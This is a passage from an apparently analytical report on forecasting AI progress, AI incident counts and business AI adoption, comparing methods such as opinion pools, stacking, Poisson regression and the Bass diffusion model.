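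The same four paths give different answers depending on what the forecaster averages. Suppose the milestone is a working month of 167 hours. The path with shrinking doublings reaches it after 13 months, the two exponentials reach it after 15 and 27 months, and the path with a ceiling never reaches it.

| What the forecaster averages | Time until the average reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Hours | 16 months |
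| Logarithms of hours | 20 months |
| Arrival times | Never |

Averaging the paths' hours gives the fast paths more weight because they contribute most of the total, while averaging arrival times gives the slow paths more weight. A single path that never arrives makes the average arrival time infinite. A forecaster can drop that path and get an average of 18 months, but this assigns zero probability to a plateau.

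Averaging probabilities avoids the problem. By month 24, two of the four equally weighted paths have passed 167 hours, so the chance of having reached the milestone is 50%. This result is the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or dates, because the choice of scale doesn't change which paths have passed the threshold. The forecast can also include a 25% chance that the milestone is never reached, which can't be shown with an average date.

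Statisticians call this method a *linear opinion pool*. The main alternative, the *Vincent average*, averages quantiles: it takes the mean of the models' medians, the mean of their 90th percentiles, and so on. Howerton and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bell-shaped forecasts, one centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The Vincent average has a single peak at 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5, while the pool has both original peaks and a standard deviation of about 13.

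The pool treats the models as alternative futures and preserves their disagreement, while the Vincent average treats them as noisy estimates of one true forecast, so high and low errors should cancel.

Howerton and colleagues compared the methods on simulated epidemics. When the epidemic models disagreed about whether immunity wears off, the pool gave better forecasts of total cases for 84% of simulated outcomes. The Vincent average put much of its probability between the two outcomes that could happen. For the height of the first peak, which waning immunity hardly affects, the Vincent average did better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

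A plateau and accelerating growth are rival accounts of AI progress, just as lasting and fading immunity are rival assumptions about a disease. Pooling their probabilities suits them better than averaging their quantiles (Vincent averaging), which would produce a moderate path that neither account supports. Two exponentials fitted to slightly different sets of tasks are more like noisy estimates of the same trend, so averaging their quantiles makes sense. A forecaster can therefore average quantiles within each group of similar models and then pool the results across groups, an approach Howerton and colleagues also consider.

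Pooling different forecasts makes the range too wide if the individual forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside their ranges as often as they should. Pooling can still improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. *Trimming* narrows the pool by discarding the most extreme values before averaging, and the median is the result of trimming as far as possible. In Howerton and colleagues' simulation of epidemic peaks with an outlying model, trimming improved the pool for 69% of outcomes, but they had chosen the outlier so that it matched none of the simulated futures. In AI forecasting, the extreme paths are the plateau and the explosion, and nobody knows in advance whether they are wrong.

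### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are the simplest choice and need no data beyond the models themselves, but they depend on which models are included. Adding a third exponential to the illustration would lower the plateau's weight from 25% to 20%, even though the plateau model is unchanged.

#### Bayesian model averaging

*Bayesian model averaging* weights each model by its probability given the data:

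weight of model k = P(data | model k) · P(model k) / Σ P(data | model j) · P(model j)

P(model k) is the probability the forecaster gave model k before seeing the data. P(data | model k) is the probability of the data under model k, averaged over all the parameter values the forecaster considered possible.

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) point out that if none is, the method puts all its weight on the candidate closest to the truth as data accumulate, however wrong that candidate may be. The combined forecast then no longer includes the variance between models.

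The weights also depend heavily on the range of parameter values that the forecaster allows. Making an already broad range ten times as wide can cut a model's weight relative to the others by a factor of about ten, even if its fitted curve does not change, because the model now spreads its probability over many values that fit badly. For example, if an exponential and a quadratic start with equal weights, allowing a range ten times as wide for the quadratic's acceleration could shift the weights to about 91% for the exponential and 9% for the quadratic, even though the data are the same and the two forecasts barely change.

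#### Stacking

*Stacking* doesn't ask which model is true. It looks for the mixture that would have predicted the data best:

choose the weights to maximize Σ log(w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + wₖpₖ(yᵢ))

Here pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model *k* gives to result *i* after being fitted to all the other results. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

An invented example shows how far the methods can differ. Models A and B forecast 100 yes-or-no results. A gave the actual outcome an 80% chance in 55 cases and a 40% chance in the other 45, while B gave it 40% in those 55 cases and 80% in the other 45. A's total log score is 6.9 points higher. One shortcut to Bayesian averaging makes each model's weight proportional to the exponential of its total score, which gives A 99.9% of the weight. Stacking gives A 65% and B 35%, because each model does better in the cases where the other does worse.

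In the reanalysis of METR's data, six points separate the best and worst curves. The exponential shortcut would turn that gap into odds of about 400 to 1, but the post's author treats the curves as tied. Yao and colleagues show that weights computed this way should allow for the chance that new data would change the scores. In their tests, this correction improved on the plain shortcut, but stacking did better still.

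*Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) notes that stacking, which combines models in a weighted mixture, cannot reproduce a truth that arises in some other way. If the horizon grows exponentially until 2028 and then more slowly because computing power runs short, no weighting of a model with lasting exponential growth and a model with an early plateau would produce that path, though their combined range might include it.

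#### Why past weights may not hold

When two models make identical predictions for the past, every pair of stacking weights has the same score, so the data can't determine the weights. The forecast still depends on them. In the illustration, if a forecaster keeps only the 4-month doubling model and the shrinking doublings model, raising the weight on shrinking doublings from 36% to 64% raises the mean horizon at 24 months from about 2,300 to 3,500 hours.

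Weights based on leave-one-out scores also mostly reward models for filling gaps in past data, and the record is too short to base the weights on backtests of distant forecasts instead. A model can get a high weight by doing well in a period when progress had causes that no longer apply. For example, the trend line for reasoning models did well in 2025 and 2026, but its score doesn't measure how accurate it would be if developers ran short of chips.

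### Whether combinations beat single models

Forecasters in other fields have tested combinations on thousands of series. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of this work and concludes that combining improves accuracy on average. It also describes the "forecast combination puzzle": simple averages are often more accurate than weighted averages that should be better in theory. Choosing good weights requires estimating how large each model's errors are and how they are correlated, and mistakes in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights improve it. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series. The review finds no agreement on whether the mean or the median works better.

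Growth curves for technology have been tested less. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, sorted 29 such models into three classes by when the curve passes its inflection point. On simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, and the combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than their components. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, reports several studies in which hybrid models were more accurate, but calls for more evidence before concluding that they are better than growth curves and other traditional methods.

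The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test on real events. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models in the United States over 79 weeks. These included an *ensemble*, which combined forecasts from other models, and a baseline that predicted no change. The ensemble had the lowest error, 39% below the baseline's. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

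The ensemble's lead over the best single models was small. The top two had errors 37% and 36% below the baseline's, and the ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model did. Combining mainly protected against choosing a bad model, since nobody knew in April 2020 which models would turn out to be good. Ten of the 28, counting the baseline itself, were no better than the baseline.

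*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* found a similar pattern. The ensemble's death forecasts beat three quarters of the component models in 30 of 32 countries, but all of them in only eight. Its case forecasts were well calibrated one week ahead but became more overconfident at longer horizons.

The ensembles did worst when the trend changed. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. In some waves, the American ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports that England's combined projections also had their largest errors around peaks and troughs.

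Trained weights helped only some of the time. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* covers three American influenza seasons, from 2022–23 to 2024–25. In each season, at least one ensemble with weights based on recent accuracy beat the plain median, but it was not always the same one, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which to choose. A version trained on the previous six weeks did better in the first two seasons and worse in the third, when hospital admissions had several peaks and changed quickly.

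All this evidence favors combining models over picking one curve, but it comes mostly from short forecasts with frequent feedback. The main COVID-19 comparison covered forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Two teams also forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. An AI forecast for 2030 reaches much further ahead, and forecasters have only one history of AI progress from which to learn how much weight to give each model.

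### Models that share the same data

The case for averaging assumes that errors partly cancel. If *n* forecasts have independent errors, each with variance *s*², the error variance of their mean is *s*²/*n*. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) uses this formula only after adjusting for dependence between the models, and it also assumes that the models are right on average. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the variance becomes

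s² · (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

Averaging four independent forecasts halves the standard error of a single forecast. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four reduces it by only 8%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 11%.

Curves fitted to METR's horizons are likely to have highly correlated errors because they use the same few dozen AI systems, the same tasks and the same estimates of how long people take. If the longest tasks are shorter than METR assumes, all the curves start too high. Agreement among ten such curves is therefore little more reassuring than agreement among three. Wang and colleagues warn that combining forecasts built in similar ways on heavily overlapping information is unlikely to improve accuracy.

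Including near-duplicate models can also shift a combined forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) combined 13 selected climate models and estimated a 72% chance of warming above 2 degrees under one emissions scenario. With all 24 available models, several of which were variants of one another, the estimate rose to 85%.

The quadratic and power-law curves in the reanalysis of METR's data pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since both accelerate and reach the 125-year horizon within six months of each other. Weighting the three curves that reach it equally gives an average date of about the end of 2030. Giving half the weight to the linear curve and splitting the rest between the two accelerating curves moves the average to May 2031. Assigning weights to classes of curves first, then dividing them within each class, keeps the average from depending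 on how many similar curves the forecaster fitted. This approach also suits Meade and Islam's finding that the class is easier to identify than the model.

Stacking gives no extra weight to an exact copy of a model, because the copy makes no new mixture possible. But it cannot correct an error in the data that affects every model. That requires forecasts based on different information, such as a projection from computing power or a survey of experts. Even these can overlap. Whitfill and colleagues' compute-based model forecasts METR's time horizon and uses its past growth, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the same measure.

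Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that past climate data have not allowed them to rank their models unambiguously, and that how to combine the models' outputs into a single path remains unresolved. The paper describes an alternative in which scientists keep several credible models and policymakers choose a policy knowing that any of the models may be correct. For AI, that would mean checking a decision against the plateau and the accelerating path separately, instead of only against their average.

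## Forecasting counts of AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Most public counts of incidents come from two databases. Human editors check every submission to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects news stories in many languages and finds far more incidents. Both series are short, so a forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Both also count only what people report, so the totals can change even if the danger stays the same.

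### Three factors in one count

A recorded count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share reported

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. *Harm per use* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and the *share reported* is the fraction of incidents that reach the database.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. Very different combinations of changes in the three factors could have produced that rise.

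| Exposure | Harm per use | Share reported | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.56 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.56 |
| × 1 | × 1.56 | × 1 | × 1.56 |
| × 1 | × 1 | × 1.56 | × 1.56 |
| × 3 | × 0.4 | × 1.3 | × 1.56 |

In the last row, each use has become less than half as dangerous and the true number of incidents has risen by only 20%, but the count grows as fast as in the other rows.

The share of AI incidents that gets reported is probably small and unstable. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies on public media reports and therefore likely undercounts incidents. One volunteer compiled about half of its reports, so a change in that person's workload could alter the trend. The share can also fall as a harm becomes common, because journalists stop treating each case as news. *A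 Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some harms are too widespread or too private to track through reports of single incidents.

New reporting laws may affect the public counts less than expected. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine or publish those reports.

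In a survey of businesses described in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's count rose by 55%. Among the organizations that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) interprets the growth from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 as a sign that safety work is falling further behind deployment. The counts cannot support that conclusion without an estimate of exposure, such as how much AI was in use each year. The annual growth rate also held roughly steady, at 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

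### A forecast from the OECD monitor

In January 2025, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, forecast the OECD monitor's monthly count to 2030. They used *exponential smoothing*, which in its simplest form is

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous level

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.3, the latest month gets 30% of the weight, the month before 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Versions for growing series smooth the month-to-month change in the same way and project it forward.

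Their data ran from January 2018 to October 2024. The count averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. From this they developed three scenarios:

| Scenario | Cebrian and colleagues' description | Monthly count by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Unchecked adoption of AI | Above 2,500 |
| Average case | Regulation slows growth | About 1,000 |
| Best case | Strong oversight, decline after 2025 | Possibly below the level of 2024 |

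Exponential smoothing uses only a series' own past values, so it cannot estimate the effect of regulation. The researchers used their own judgment to link each path to a level of oversight. They also give no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the worst case is unlikely or close to the central expectation.

The number of incidents could exceed the worst case of 2,500 a month by the end of 2029. The count grew from 20 a month to 500 in about five and a half years, or roughly 80% a year. If that rate continued, it would pass 15,000 a month by the same date. Reaching 2,500 would take growth of only about 30% a year.

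Cebrian and colleagues also describe a case where a company's decision did break a trend. They used a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to get around an AI model's safeguards. In June 2023 an OpenAI update to ChatGPT made such prompts harder to use, and their number then fell. An extrapolation from the months before June would have continued upward.

The forecast is hard to test against more recent figures from the monitor. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, but these figures exclude hazards, meaning potential dangers that have not yet caused harm. Cebrian and colleagues included hazards, so the apparent fall from the earlier peak of 844 to 326 may come entirely from the difference in definition.

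### A forecast from the AI Incident Database

At a forecasting hackathon in November 2025, a team forecast the AI Incident Database's yearly count with *Poisson regression*, a standard method for counts. In outline, their model is

log of expected count = a + b · year + c · (years since 2021)

where the last term is zero before 2021 and lets growth change in that year. Because the left side is a logarithm, the model extends recent growth as an exponential. The team also gave recent years more weight and added a rule that prevents the forecast from dipping.

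The median forecast is 302 incidents for 2025 and 1,902 for 2030, with a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. The median grows by about 44% a year, doubling roughly every 23 months.

Methods designed for counts avoid some absurd results, such as negative numbers of incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) forecast incidents with self-driving cars using a method for continuous data, and their 95% interval ran from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month. But a pure Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, so with 300 expected incidents the standard deviation is about 17. Real counts can vary much more. Abraham and colleagues report variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their data, although the figure for self-driving cars drops to 1.2 when they count each incident once, by the date it happened. At 12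 times the mean, the standard deviation for 300 expected incidents would be 60. The hackathon team allowed for this extra variation in its simulations.

#### How the team set the interval

The team backtested the model on three years, forecasting one year ahead each time.

| Year | Forecast | Count in the team's data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −29 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | −11 |

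The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a baseline that scaled up the average of the last three years. The baseline was closer in two of the three forecast years, so the model's lower average error came entirely from 2024. All three of the model's forecasts were too low.

The team then adjusted the width of the interval until it contained all three outcomes. Three years are far too few to show that an interval has 90% coverage. If the outcomes are independent, an interval with 90% coverage contains all three 73% of the time, but one with 70% coverage also does so 34% of the time. These years are also not an independent test, because the team used them to choose the width.

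Errors in the growth rate also compound over the five years to 2030. If the true annual growth rate is ten percentage points above the median, the count will be 7% above the forecast after one year and 40% above it after five. Widening the simulated range can allow for some of this error, but not for the chance that growth follows a different kind of curve.

#### The claim of a 6- to 11-fold increase

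The team's headline result is that incidents could increase 6 to 11 times within five years. They divided the ends of the 2030 interval by 215, which they describe as the figure for 2025. But their table gives 215 as the total for 2024, so these multiples cover six years. The table's median for 2025 is 302, which makes the five-year increase about 4 to 8 times.

The forecast by type of incident needs similar caution, because the model is designed to give extra weight to types whose share has recently surged. Malicious use had just risen from 26% to 39% of incidents in one year. The team expects it to grow most, from 83 incidents in 2024 to 691 in 2030, and recommends that policymakers give it priority.

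### Counts that change after publication

Stanford HAI counts 362 AI incidents in 2025, 20% above the team's median forecast of 302, although the team already had part of that year's data. The comparison is not exact because, as Stanford HAI warns, editors keep adding incidents to earlier years, so a year's count depends on when someone downloads the database.

The 2024 edition of *Responsible AI*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, gave 123 incidents for 2023. The table compares this edition with later versions. In the AI Index columns, the figures of 93 for 2022 and 149 for 2023 are calculated from reported growth rates.

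| Year of the incidents | AI Index 2024 | AI Index 2025 | Hackathon data, late 2025 | AI Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 | | 98 | |
| 2023 | 123 | 149 | 149 | |
| 2024 | | 233 | 215 | 233 |
| 2025 | | | 302 (forecast) | 362 |

The incident count for 2023 grew by 21% between two editions. The 56% growth reported for 2024 is relative to this revised count, which editors had had an extra year to complete, whereas the 2024 count was new. Growth between the first published counts for each year, 123 for 2023 and 233 for 2024, was 89%.

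Late additions do not explain why the hackathon data have fewer incidents for 2024 than the AI Index had published months before. The team merged the database with a separate file of risk labels, and incidents without a label may have dropped out. If the same proportion were missing in 2025, Stanford's count of 362 would correspond to about 334 in the team's data. The forecast would still be too low for the fourth year in a row, but by a smaller margin.

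### Three curves through three counts

The AI Index counts were 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts show how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. A straight line would add the average increase of 106.5 incidents each year, while an exponential curve would multiply the count by the average ratio, √(362/149), or 1.56. In a quadratic curve, the increase itself rises by the same amount each year. It was 84 in 2024 and 129 in 2025, so the next would be 174.

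| Curve | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly increase | 470 | 680 | 890 |
| Quadratic | 540 | 1,020 | 1,680 |
| Constant ratio | 560 | 1,370 | 3,300 |
| Hackathon median | 438 | 907 | 1,902 |

The highest result for 2030 is almost four times the lowest. Both lie outside the hackathon team's 90% interval of 1,250 to 2,500, so the choice of curve matters more than all the uncertainty the team simulated. The team's forecast also starts below every curve in the table and ends above two of them.

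The constant ratio fits the three counts almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of exponential growth. The yearly increase was 45 larger in 2025 than in 2024. Even if the counts had only Poisson variation, that difference would have a standard deviation of about 38, so a steady yearly increase is still compatible with the data. Adding the 98 incidents of 2022 strengthens the case for exponential growth, because the yearly increases are then 51, 84 and 129.

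The count for 2026 may not be enough to tell whether a constant ratio or a constant increase fits better. The constant-ratio forecast for that year is 20% higher than the constant-increase forecast, and the count for 2023 changed by about as much after it was first published.

Growth in recorded incidents will probably slow eventually, for reasons that past counts don't show. The hackathon team accepts that incidents would probably level off once AI reached full adoption. Recording is also limited by the database's editors, who now add roughly one incident a day and would need to add about nine to record 3,300 a year. Without more editors or more automation, the share of incidents recorded would fall, and the recorded curve would flatten even if the true number kept rising.

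### Dividing by exposure

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use shows whether each use is becoming more dangerous. Self-driving cars are the best case for this method. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and the number of miles driven each year.

Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for delays in media reports raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers then used the same rules to assign each month of both series to a phase, such as "rapid expansion." The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. A forecaster with only the media-based count would have learned very little about when collisions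 rose or fell.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the database recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat while the rate declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, explains the incidents. That is plausible, but the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The mileage data also cover only California, while the incidents come from several places.

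Nobody has a measure equivalent to mileage for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months and adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake." The adjusted series moved to a higher level in March 2022, while the raw count surged only in 2023. Stars measure programmers' interest, not how many fakes people make or victims they target. Abraham and colleagues therefore say their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

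### Correcting for reporting delay

The most recent months in a database always look too quiet because some reports have not arrived. *Nowcasting*, which epidemiologists use for the same problem, estimates the missing part:

corrected count = count so far / share of reports expected by now

Abraham and colleagues used past reporting delays to estimate the share of incidents reported within a given time. For self-driving cars, their fitted curve implies that about 59% of the incidents that will eventually appear have a report within 30 days, and about 82% within 180 days. If three incidents have been recorded for a month that ended 30 days ago, the estimated eventual total is therefore about five.

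Delays differ greatly by type of incident. They averaged 170 days for self-driving cars, but the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, so a single correction for the whole database would be wrong for both. Delays can also change when editors change their practices, and Abraham and colleagues leave modeling such changes to future work.

Their correction covers the delay between an incident and the news report about it, but not the delay between the report and the incident's entry in the database. Editors may add an incident much later, as they did with many from 2023. Measuring this second delay requires old copies of the database, and the hackathon team suggested using weekly copies that go back to March 2021. Correcting for both delays would still miss incidents that nobody ever reports.

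### Classifying harm relative to use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for cases in which nobody can measure risk precisely. The analyst begins with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods and classifies the change:

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
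|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

A case is unclassifiable if the data do not support a clear answer. The method ranks evidence in tiers, from direct measurement to combinations of partial sources to expert judgment. When experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is Americans who discuss suicide or self-harm with chatbots. They estimated the number of such conversations from OpenAI's user figures, its market share and its statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then estimated how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

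| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The case counts as mitigating, even though total harm rose by about 1.6 million conversations. With rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% weight to "mitigating," 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating."

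The last row and the formula for a recorded count show how misleading the database alone would be. Exposure tripled and harm per use fell by 44%, so a sixfold rise in entries implies that the share of incidents reported grew about 3.6 times. That estimate is very rough because the count started at two entries, and some later entries describe safety tests or general warnings.

The fall in harm per use is estimated from one company's data. Mengesha and colleagues took the rate of harmful responses from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, which improved sharply after July 2025, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. Google had not published comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. If other chatbots improved less than OpenAI's, harm per use fell less than the table shows.

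Deliberate attacks are harder still, because attackers do not disclose how often they use AI and their failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a broad population as the exposure, instead of the people criminals had targeted.

The scheme describes a change between two past periods, so a forecast also needs a projection for each factor. If harmful responses per conversation fall by another 44% in 2026, whether the number of harmful conversations rises or falls will depend on how much the use of AI grows. The number would rise from 4 million to 6.7 million if exposure triples again, but fall to 3.3 million if exposure grows by only half.

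## Forecasting adoption and electricity use

Forecasters can use knowledge from outside the data to rule out some curves for adoption and electricity use in advance. The share of firms that use AI cannot exceed 100%, and AI's electricity use is the product of two quantities that engineers can estimate separately.

### Extending the Census share to 2031

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. A typical round brings in about 20,000 responses, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). About 18% of firms said yes in November 2025. By the end of July 2026 the share was 22%, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026). The next table projects five years ahead from these two figures.

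| Curve | What stays constant | July 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The share gains half a point a month | 52% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | The odds grow 1.28-fold every eight months | 65% |
| Exponential | The share grows 1.22-fold every eight months | 99% |

The odds are the share of users divided by the share of non-users. They rose from 18/82, or 0.22, to 22/78, or 0.28, a factor of about 1.28. Sixty months contain 7.5 periods of eight months, so at that rate the odds reach 0.28 × 1.28^7.5 by July 2031, or about 1.85, which corresponds to a share of 65%.

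The exponential passes 100% about two weeks later, so it cannot describe the whole period to 2031 and beyond. The straight line also passes 100%, but not until 2039.

The true ceiling on adoption may be below 100%, because some firms may never have a use for AI. Early data are a poor guide to where a logistic curve levels off, but the ceiling affects this forecast less than usual. The forecast for 2031 is 59% with a ceiling of 80%, and 51% with a ceiling of 60%.

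### The Bass model

A logistic curve assumes that adoption spreads only by imitation. Firms also adopt because of advertising, news or a supplier's offer, even if they know no other user. Frank Bass included both influences in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The share who have not yet adopted is 1 − *F*, and those remaining adopt at the rate *p* + *qF*. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, measures outside influence, which is present from the start. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures the influence of earlier adopters, which grows with their number. Multiplying *F* by the market potential *m*, the number of people who will ever adopt, gives the number who have adopted so far.

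Starting from no adopters, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p+q)t))

When *p* is zero, the equation is logistic, and adoption needs some initial users to copy. When *q* is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on. When *q* is larger than *p*, the number of new adopters per year peaks at F = ½(1 − p/q), a little before the halfway point. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, describes their use in planning factory capacity and inventories.

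Two observations cannot determine both *p* and *q*, even if the ceiling is known. All three versions in the next table pass through 18% and 22%.

| Source of new adoption | p, per year | q, per year | July 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside influence only | 0.075 | 0 | 46% |
| Both | 0.035 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Imitation only (logistic) | 0 | 0.376 | 65% |

With a ceiling of 100%, the model's forecasts range from 46% to 65%. This range is much narrower than one that includes the exponential forecast, entirely because of the assumption about how adoption works.

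More data do not always improve forecasts while adoption is still low. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to solar installations and tested it on later quarters. The model's forecasts were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of households' individual decisions, because the data did not yet show the S-shape that the Bass formula requires.

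*Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes three ways to forecast when there is little data: managers' judgment, coefficients borrowed from similar products, and Bayesian methods, which treat the coefficients as uncertain and update them as sales data come in. Borrowing coefficients is difficult for AI because few researchers have built quantitative models of its diffusion, according to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026). Coefficients from older technologies could also be too low, since the paper cites one study of a US college or university where adoption was 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks.

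The Census series also measures something slightly different from what the Bass model describes. The model treats adoption as permanent, but the Census figure counts use in the last two weeks, so it can fall if firms lose interest. Tran notes that businesses in Montana and North Dakota expected a decline over the following six months.

### What the newer rounds add

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the result of every round that used the current question. The exact shares were 17.3% for the period ending November 16, 2025 and 21.8% for the one ending July 26, 2026. By October 4 the share was 24.6%.

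| Two points used | Linear, July 2031 | Logistic, July 2031 | Exponential, July 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% and 22%, eight months apart | 52% | 65% | 99% |
| 17.3% (November 16) and 21.8% (July 26) | 54% | 69% | 116% |
| 17.3% (November 16) and 24.6% (October 4) | 64% | 79% | 168% |

Undoing the rounding moves the logistic forecast by four points, and adding ten more weeks of data moves it by another ten points. With the added data, the straight-line forecast ends almost where the earlier logistic forecast did.

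These ten weeks do not show which curve is right. From the rounded figures, the linear, logistic and exponential curves, and the version with outside influence only, all predicted between 23.1% and 23.3% for early October, which was more than a percentage point too low.

Survey noise explains part of the problem. The reported share of firms using AI fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two survey rounds in January and February 2026, although so many firms are unlikely to have stopped using AI in two weeks. If a forecast uses two measurements eight months apart, an error of one percentage point in the measured rise changes the linear result for 2031 by 7.5 percentage points.

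Fitting a least-squares line to all 24 rounds reduces the noise. The line rises 8.1 points a year and reaches about 63% in July 2031. But the share rose only 2.5 points from mid-November to mid-April, then another 4.8 points by early October. Eleven months of data are too few to tell whether the faster pace will last.

Analysts have already been wrong about a slowdown. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used Census results released on November 20 to argue that business adoption was flatlining. It estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a point to 11%, with a sharp drop among the largest firms. The dip may have been real, but adoption had not peaked. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that the share among firms with at least 250 employees, under the new question, rose from about 30% in February 2026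 to about 40% in October.

The national figure gives each firm equal weight, so the largest firms have little effect on it. Allen notes that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that AI use grew from December to May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. A forecast above 50% therefore depends mainly on adoption by very small businesses.

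Firms' plans provide a short-range check that does not depend on a curve. In the survey's AI supplement, which covered November 2025 to January 2026, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Adoption reached 21.8% in late July. That month, firms expected it to rise another three percentage points within six months, and most of that rise had happened by October. Plans were less reliable at the start of the series. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected adoption to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's description of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

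### How the question broke the series

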